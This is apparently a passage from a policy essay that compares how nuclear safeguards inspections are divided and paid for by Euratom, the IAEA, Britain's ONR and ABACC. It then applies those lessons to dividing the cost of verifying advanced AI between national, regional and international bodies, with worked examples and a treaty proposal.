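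Operators' costs look higher than expected. BEIS had forecast one-off costs of about £650,000 for the whole industry, plus £80,000 a year. For its *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023), DESNZ, the ministry that took over energy policy, asked the main operators what they had spent. Most of those who gave a figure put it between £400,000 and £900,000 over two and a half years. A single operator may therefore have spent about as much as BEIS had forecast for all of them, although some answers may include ONR's fees. None of the operators named a specific economic benefit.

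Charging operators for inspections changes their incentives. Under Euratom, an unnecessary inspection took up some of a British operator's working time, while EU taxpayers paid for the inspector. An operator that also pays for the inspector has more reason to object to waste, but also to worthwhile inspections.

The separate British system has also created some new work. British rules require different reports from those in the IAEA agreement, so ONR has to convert operators' data before sending them to the IAEA. The converted reports do not always match the records at the sites, and ONR is still helping the IAEA to understand the differences.

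### Argentina and Brazil: two neighbours inspect each other

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and both had developed uranium enrichment outside international safeguards. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), headquartered in Rio de Janeiro, to check that both did so.

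In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in both countries. It took effect in 1994. Its rules on verification, duplication and costs resemble those of Euratom's 1973 agreement, so each party pays for its own responsibilities.

ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Most of these inspectors work for nuclear organisations in their own countries, and ABACC calls on them for particular missions. It therefore needs only a small permanent staff, whereas Euratom's inspectors are full-time EU officials. This makes ABACC look cheaper than it is, because its budget probably leaves out much of the inspectors' ordinary pay. An Argentine laboratory that lends a chemist for a week loses that week's work, even if ABACC covers the travel.

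Argentina and Brazil fund ABACC equally, although Brazil's economy is much larger. If they split the budget in proportion to their United Nations assessments, Brazil would pay about three quarters of it. Equal payment fits an agency in which each country appoints half of the governing commission. Euratom's members instead pay through the EU budget, where a country's contribution depends little on how much inspection it receives.

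ABACC does little to reduce what Argentina and Brazil pay the IAEA, because together they provide only about 2% to 3% of its regular budget. If ABACC takes over a necessary inspection day that costs €1,000, they pay the full €1,000 and save at most about €30 in contributions. EU payers in the same position save €230. Argentina and Brazil must therefore value ABACC mainly for other reasons, above all the chance to look inside each other's plants.

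Argentina and Brazil have also gained diplomatically. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, tightened its rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Buyers would normally need an Additional Protocol, but the group accepted a regional accounting and control arrangement instead for the time being. This suited both countries, as neither had an Additional Protocol.

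ABACC and the IAEA share some cameras, seals and measuring instruments to save on equipment. Sharing raises the same doubts about independence as it does in Europe. ABACC has less money to develop technology than the Commission, which has its own Joint Research Centre, and it has drawn on outside help, including from American national laboratories.

Whether ABACC is as independent as Euratom depends on the danger. An Argentine inspector has a strong national interest in finding a secret Brazilian weapons programme, perhaps stronger than a Euratom official has when inspecting an allied country. But if both governments wanted to hide something from the rest of the world, ABACC would be a weak check, because they control its commission and there is no third member to object. In Euratom, far more people and governments would have to agree to stay silent.

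ABACC also has weaker powers than the Commission. It cannot impose sanctions on an operator, and must report problems to the two governments. If one government commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the bilateral agreement and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

These limits make the IAEA's separate conclusion especially important. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect the design. ABACC's involvement did not resolve the dispute, and the IAEA negotiated its own arrangement that let inspectors check the surrounding pipes and valves while the centrifuges stayed hidden.

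| Case | Who inspects | Who pays | Who draws the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Euratom at all civil sites; the IAEA at sites it selects | EU budget for Euratom; IAEA members for most IAEA work | The Commission for all civil material; the IAEA for the selected sites |
| Britain until the end of 2020 | As in France | EU budget, including some operating costs of IAEA inspections; IAEA members for the rest | As in France |
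| Britain since 2021 | ONR at civil sites; the IAEA at sites it selects | Operators for most of ONR's work since April 2022; IAEA members for most IAEA work | ONR on operators' compliance; the IAEA for the selected sites |
| Argentina and Brazil | ABACC, using each country's inspectors in the other; the IAEA in both | The two governments equally for ABACC; IAEA members for the IAEA | ABACC and the IAEA separately |

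## Splitting the cost of AI verification between national, regional and international bodies

No international inspectorate checks AI developers. National institutes test the most capable models, the EU regulates the companies that offer them in Europe, and several of these bodies have run tests together. If governments agreed on international limits for AI, they would need to verify that developers or states complied, for example by testing models or inspecting data centres. They would then have to decide, as Euratom and the IAEA did, which body carries out each check and who pays for it.

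### Who checks advanced AI in late 2026

The EU has legal powers over AI developers that Britain lacks. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and to order them to correct breaches and fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's AI Office oversees these providers, while national authorities enforce the EU's AI Act for most other systems (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The two levels mainly divide the work by subject, so a French authority and the AI Office should rarely need to test the same model.

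The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. One set asked developers about safety, security and independent external evaluations of their models. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Starting with documents is cheaper than testing every model, but like the Commission's 2006 plan for nuclear audits, it relies heavily on what companies report.

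Few people are available for this work. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the whole AI Office has about 145 staff, about 35 of whom oversee the most capable models, and suggests that the job will probably need more than 150. Recruitment is slow, partly because the EU's rigid pay scales cannot match private salaries. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) lists 36 staff in the evaluation unit, while AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 additional people who will monitor AI companies. These groups may overlap, so adding the figures together could count some people twice.

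Britain's AI Security Institute reports £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. At the article's implied exchange rate, the British institute has about nine times as much. The article also gives £360 million for the British institute, presumably a total for several years.

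Funding has not guaranteed the institute access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get access to new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to hold the models back until a US review was complete. The following month, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*,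 The Indian Express).

The 1973 nuclear agreement gave the IAEA a right to inspect before it divided any work, so a supplier in another country could not leave the IAEA's inspectors with nothing to do. If an AI agreement divided costs without securing access, governments might have to pay for an inspectorate that could not inspect.

Private evaluators also test models, sometimes for the companies that make them. When the developer pays, taxpayers save money, but the evaluator may hesitate to publish unfavorable results about a customer. A public body could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluator and charging the developer, much as Britain's nuclear regulator charges operators for inspections.

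### What the institutes already do together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network already includes a regional body, the EU, and one of its member states, France. China has a similar institute but is not a member of the network.

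The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint testing exercises. The European Commission reports that the first two took place in San Francisco in November 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. In the first, members compared how differences in their methods affected the results. The network says it ran these tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. The second exercise examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

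The same three countries led the third exercise, which tested AI agents (systems that plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks). *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity as the problems the exercise covered.

The members deliberately duplicated this work to find out whether their methods gave the same answers. Nuclear laboratories make a similar check when they all analyse the same kind of uranium. The exercises did not replace anyone's own testing, so they probably added to the members' costs in the short term. They could save money later if they give one institute enough confidence in another's results to skip some tests.

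The overlap in the institutes' routine work is harder to judge. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, so other governments abroad had little chance to duplicate its work. The EU can now demand access too, so the same developer could face questions from British, EU and US officials about one model.

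Smaller groups also cooperate. IT Pro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes an agreement between the British institute and a new Australian one on joint research, testing practices and staff exchanges. If Australia pays the salary of an Australian specialist who spends six months in London, the two countries share a cost without a common budget.

### What the proposals say about payment

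Writers on international AI governance often use the IAEA as a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) does so, and cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos, who sorted proposed AI institutions into seven types and found that the IAEA was often the example for bodies that enforce rules. In Europe, a regional inspectorate, Euratom, does much of the same work as the IAEA. The comparisons with Euratom below are inferred from the nuclear record, and the writers on AI governance may not share them.

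An early proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), would leave most of the inspecting to national governments. Each country's regulator would deal with its own companies, and an International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulators' rules and enforcement met common standards. Participating countries would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell them specialised chips.

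Under this division, the regulators would do most of the work, so national taxpayers or the companies themselves would presumably pay for it. Trager and colleagues argue that poorer countries could take part cheaply if the new organisation monitored companies for them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, does not mention who would fund the organisation. The source of funding matters most for this monitoring service. If a country paid a fee for each inspection, the service would save it only the expense of building its own inspectorate. If the money came from a general budget, other members would subsidise it, as other EU countries subsidised Euratom's inspections in Britain.

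Certification also raises the problem that American officials had with Euratom in the 1960s, when they could validate its techniques but not check its results. An AI organisation that reviewed only a regulator's procedures might have the same problem. To certify the regulator with confidence, it would have to see some of the regulator's evidence and repeat some of its tests.

A later proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), explicitly covers payment. It includes a draft treaty that would stop countries from building AI capable of destroying humanity. All four lead authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members.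 A technical body under the council would track AI chips and monitor their use.

Under Article III of the draft, the council's members would fund the regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale the council chooses. The United States and China would therefore pay the whole regular budget at first, and other countries would contribute only after joining the council. The IAEA divides its costs among all its members, including many with no nuclear plants. The draft's rule is simpler to negotiate, but a country that stayed off the council would benefit from the inspections for free and have no vote on them.

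Either of the first two members could also block the contribution scale, because the council decides by consensus. An equal split would be the obvious compromise, and Argentina and Brazil fund their joint nuclear inspectorate that way. It would become harder to defend if a third, much poorer country joined.

The draft adds inspectors from the two governments to those of the technical body. Before a developer could start a large training run, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. Neither Article III nor the article on training specifies who pays these inspectors. Each government would presumably pay its own, which would put them outside the common budget, as Euratom's inspectors are outside the IAEA's.

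Other proposals build on existing institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the network of national institutes and the international AI summits eventually lead to an International AI Agency, with trial inspections of data centres along the way. It cautions that such inspections are a long-term goal, since the IAEA took about 13 years after its founding to agree a model for nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

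*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses peer review, in which governments agree on common standards and then examine one another's compliance. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, works this way without a formal treaty. Peer review would probably require only a small central budget if countries lent specialists, but the published budget would leave out their ordinary salaries, as it does for Argentina and Brazil's agency.

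The choice of technology also affects who pays. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that many of the ideal technical tools for verification are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. An early agreement would therefore need many inspectors. After 1992, Euratom and the IAEA replaced some in-person inspection work with cameras and automatic instruments. Governments that expected a similar change in AI verification might jointly fund research into the tools from the start, even if each paid its own inspectors.

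### A worked example

Under the nuclear agreement, how the inspectorates divide the work largely determines how they divide the cost. An AI agreement could set the shares of work and cost separately, and an example with invented numbers shows why that might help.

A region's AI developers need 600 days of inspection a year. A regional body and an international body could each do the work at the same cost per day. Taxpayers in the region supply 40% of the international body's budget. The table gives all costs in inspection-days.

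| Arrangement | Regional body's work | International body's work | Total | Region pays | Other countries pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bodies do everything | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 840 | 360 |
| The regional body does everything, and the international body rechecks 25% | 600 | 150 | 750 | 660 | 90 |
| Each does half, and the international body rechecks 25% of the region's half | 300 | 375 | 675 | 450 | 225 |
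| Each does half and rechecks 25% of the other's half | 375 | 375 | 750 | 525 | 225 |

In the second arrangement, for instance, the region pays for its own 600 days and 40% of the international body's 150, a total of 660 days.

The third arrangement takes the fewest days, but only because the regional body accepts half of the results without checking any of them. A regional body with its own legal duty, like the Commission's under the Euratom Treaty, might not be able to do that. Adding its rechecks brings the total to 750 days, the same as in the second arrangement, but the region covers 135 fewer days than in the second arrangement and other countries cover 135 more.

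The region pays least in the third arrangement and the other countries pay least in the second, so they would disagree about which is best. If each side had to pay for its own work, the other countries could reasonably refuse to move from the second arrangement to the third, even though the move would save 75 days in total.

A separate payment could solve this. If the region gave the other countries the value of 170 inspection-days under the third arrangement, both sides would pay less than under the second. The region would pay 620 in all instead of 660, and the others would pay 55 instead of 90. The 1973 agreement does not provide for such a payment.

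The example assumes that rechecking a quarter of the work costs a quarter as much. That may be too optimistic for AI, where evaluators have to prepare before they can run a single test. They choose or write questions, adapt software, and find out how to get the best performance from the model. If this preparation took 200 of the region's 600 days, the cost of a 25% recheck would depend on whether the international body could use the region's tools:

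| Tools for the recheck | International body's work | Total | Region pays | Other countries pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 300 | 900 | 720 | 180 |
| The region's | 100 | 700 | 640 | 60 |

Separate tools add 200 days to the total, but they protect against a fault in the region's tools, which a recheck with the same tools would repeat. The two bodies could compromise by sharing most of the software and building separate versions for a few of the most important tests.

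Software for testing AI models, unlike nuclear equipment, costs almost nothing to copy. Once two bodies trust a test, the second can repeat it without buying more equipment, and without travelling if it has remote access to the model. It might then recheck much more than a quarter. Somebody still has to pay for the computing power and staff time needed to run the tests.

### Finding a unit to count

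Nuclear inspectors measure a plant's stock in kilograms and its inspection effort in person-days, and the 1973 agreement links the two by formula. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent physical measurements. Without an agreed unit, two bodies would find it hard to decide how much inspection a developer needs, let alone how to share it.

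Computing power is the most developed substitute. Scher and colleagues use two units. Training is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are the basic calculations that a chip performs. Chips are measured in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Their draft would:

- leave training runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored,
- require reporting, approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP,
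- prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and
- allow groups of chips outside monitored sites only up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The two units work together. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, they would need about 15 days to reach the level that requires approval and four years to reach the prohibited level. Someone with an unmonitored group of chips could secretly break the reporting rule, but would struggle to complete a prohibited run.

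Governments could use units such as H100-equivalents to set ceilings on inspection, as the nuclear agreement does with effective kilograms. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents might get more inspector time than one with 1,000, though not a hundred times more. Like the nuclear ceilings, these would reflect a site's size better than its need for inspection.

A limit on computing power also goes out of date faster than a limit on plutonium, because better methods get more capability from the same amount of computation. If training became four times as efficient, a permitted run just below 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model comparable to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. The draft therefore lets the head of the technical body change the limit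 immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Without a quick way to change them, the limits could become as outdated as the nuclear rules on inspection effort were by 1979, and in much less time.

### Agreeing on what a test shows

Much of the saving in Europe came from dropping visits that the IAEA's inspection criteria did not require. Officials could identify those visits because they had written criteria, whereas AI evaluators have only begun to write theirs.

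In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) completed its first guide to good practice. The guide covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It does not cover tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task such as making a weapon, or how to interpret results. The network has therefore agreed on practices for the tests that are easiest to repeat, while many of the expensive tests lack common rules.

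Even a simple test gives different results each time. If a model can solve 60% of a large pool of questions, an evaluator who picks 100 at random will rarely find that it solves exactly 60. The standard deviation of the difference between two evaluators' scores is:

√(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the model's true success rate and n is the number of questions that each evaluator picks independently. With 100 questions each, the standard deviation is about seven percentage points, so a gap of up to 14 points between their results would not be surprising. With 1,000 each, the standard deviation falls to about two points, and a ten-point gap would be strong evidence that something was wrong. An AI recheck therefore needs a statistical test like the one used for nuclear material unaccounted for.

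AI tests with more questions cost more to run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends choosing a number of questions that balances statistical reliability against the budget, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice. In a shared system, someone would have to decide whether they do, because a body that receives another's results is also affected by any cost-cutting in the tests.

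Evaluators' skill can affect their results more than chance does. A model may fail a task with one evaluator and succeed with another who gives it clearer instructions or more attempts. If a regional body reports that a model cannot plan a cyberattack and the international body finds that it can, the regional body may have been dishonest or only less skilled at testing the model.

Shared tools are a partial solution. The network's guide calls for the same scoring rules whenever evaluators compare models, but allows the instructions given to a model to vary where necessary. Evaluators should record each change they make and why. A second body could then repeat the first body's test exactly to check for mistakes or falsification, and separately try to get better performance from the model to check for missed capabilities. Checking for missed capabilities needs specialists and probably costs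 more, so the partners would save most by sharing the work of repeating tests.

A model that has seen test questions during training may score well without having the ability they are supposed to measure. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the questions private. Sharing them with another institute saves work but gives more people a chance to leak them. The partners could share software and scoring rules while each keeps some questions to itself, just as Euratom and the IAEA use separate versions of the same ultrasonic seal.

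### Models that change and copies that multiply

A drum of uranium that inspectors sealed in March is still the same drum in June, but an AI developer may have updated its model several times by then. If the regional body tested the March version and the international body tested the June version, the international body could learn little about the regional body's honesty from a difference between their results.

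The developer could keep an unchanged copy of each version that inspectors had tested. Inspectors could identify the copy by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if the file were altered. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers would have to give the technical body, on request, saved versions of a model during and after a monitored training run. A later recheck would then test the same version that inspectors had tested before, although it might reveal little about the model the public was using by then.

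Updates also increase the total inspection time. A fuel plant takes stock once a year, but a developer might release several important versions in that time. Inspecting four versions from the beginning, at 50 days each, would take 200 days. Spending 50 days on the first and ten on each update would take 80. Inspectors could save this time without a partner, but only if someone can tell in advance that an update is minor.

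The nuclear analogy fails more fundamentally because a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can be copied. When a fuel plant ships 150 kg of uranium, its stock falls by 150 kg and the receiving plant's stock rises by the same amount. A developer can send a copy of the weights and still have the original. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, anyone with access to the weights can copy and distribute them without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material. Stocktaking therefore cannot prove that a model exists in only one place.

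Counting chips avoids part of this difficulty. A chip can be in only one building, a few companies make the advanced ones, and frontier training needs thousands of them. National authorities could keep accounts of chips, much as Euratom does for uranium, and an international body could recheck a random sample. But chip accounts cannot show whether somebody has copied a finished model onto computers outside the system, and using a model takes far less computing power than training one.

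### Few developers' countries and many that want answers

Several countries with their own nuclear industries shared Euratom's costs. AI development is more concentrated. Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centres of most frontier development, and AP calls the EU a distant third. Most governments that would want to know whether the leading developers were following the rules would have little to inspect in their own countries.

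In the worked example, then, the "region" is more likely to be the United States than the EU. If the United States paid 25% of the international body's budget, as it does at the IAEA, it would fund 750 days under full duplication instead of 840, and other countries would fund 450. Those countries would save a great deal if American officials did most of the inspecting, but they would depend on American findings about American companies.

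Euratom inspects European plants, whereas the EU's AI Office mostly has to oversee foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. The AI Office would be a third body with an interest in the same model, after the developer's own government and the international inspectorate. If all three did the full 600 days of work, they would need 1,800 days in total. If one did all the work and the other two each rechecked 25% of it, they would need 900.

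The two rechecking bodies could coordinate further by choosing different quarters of the results to recheck. Half of the results would then get a second check for the same 300 days. If the bodies chose independently, their samples would overlap, and on average about 44% of the results would get a second check. The AI Office would benefit from the additional coverage only if it trusted the international body's checks.

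A host government can also interfere with an agreed division of labour. The reports about British access in September 2026 illustrate this risk, even though the institute later received new models. In the United States, an international inspectorate would need a legal right of entry that did not depend on the companies' goodwill or on the administration in office. Otherwise it might have to pay staff year-round without knowing when they could work.

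### Paying for a rival's doubts

Euratom's officials worked for a common institution, so West Germany and Italy did not have to trust each other's inspectors. The United States and China have no such institution, so Beijing would have little reason to accept an American institute's report that an American model was within the agreed limits, however competent the institute was.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues keeps much of the duplication. American inspectors, Chinese inspectors and the international technical body would all examine the same training plans. If each sent one person for five days, one review would take 15 person-days, compared with five under "one job, one person". The draft deliberately has the two powers verify separately, since each would want to verify compliance to its own satisfaction.

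Random rechecks could replace some of this work. The international body might examine every plan, while each government rechecked a quarter of them, chosen after it had seen the results. The average review would then take 7.5 days instead of 15, with five for the first examination and 2.5 for the rechecks, which would halve the cost if every body's daily costs were equal. As in the nuclear case, random rechecks work well against falsification that affects many results but badly against a single false one. That is a serious weakness if one hidden training run could cause a disaster, so governments might still insist on attending every review of the largest runs and save money only on smaller ones.

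A nuclear inspector can weigh a drum without being as skilled as the plant's own engineers, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that verifying an AI system's capabilities requires an inspector as capable as the organisation it inspects. If so, even a body that rechecked only a few results would need expensive experts and its own computing power. The AI Office's trouble with recruitment suggests that small countries, and perhaps an international agency with fixed salaries, would struggle to hire those experts.

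That strengthens the case for a shared pool of specialists, such as the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues proposed. It also makes independence harder, because the same few experts might prepare the original test, advise the developer and carry out the recheck. Governments could pay for separate teams on the most dangerous subjects and share specialists for the rest.

Companies limit how many inspectors they will accept because they want to protect commercial secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI developers have similar fears, and a rival government might want to learn their methods and use them. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, companies would deal with their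 domestic regulator unless their government asked the international body to monitor them. This protects secrets but provides less independent evidence. Scher and colleagues would admit foreign inspectors but forbid them to take away data or storage devices.

Brazil and the IAEA compromised at the Resende enrichment plant, where inspectors could check the pipes and valves but not see the centrifuges. An AI equivalent might let foreign inspectors choose the tests and watch the results on a computer inside the developer's building, without letting them copy the model. The developer's own government could prepare the computer, but the inspectors would need a way to confirm that it was running the right model and reporting the model's answers accurately. As with shared cameras in Europe, whoever paid for that protection could spend more by sharing than by working alone.
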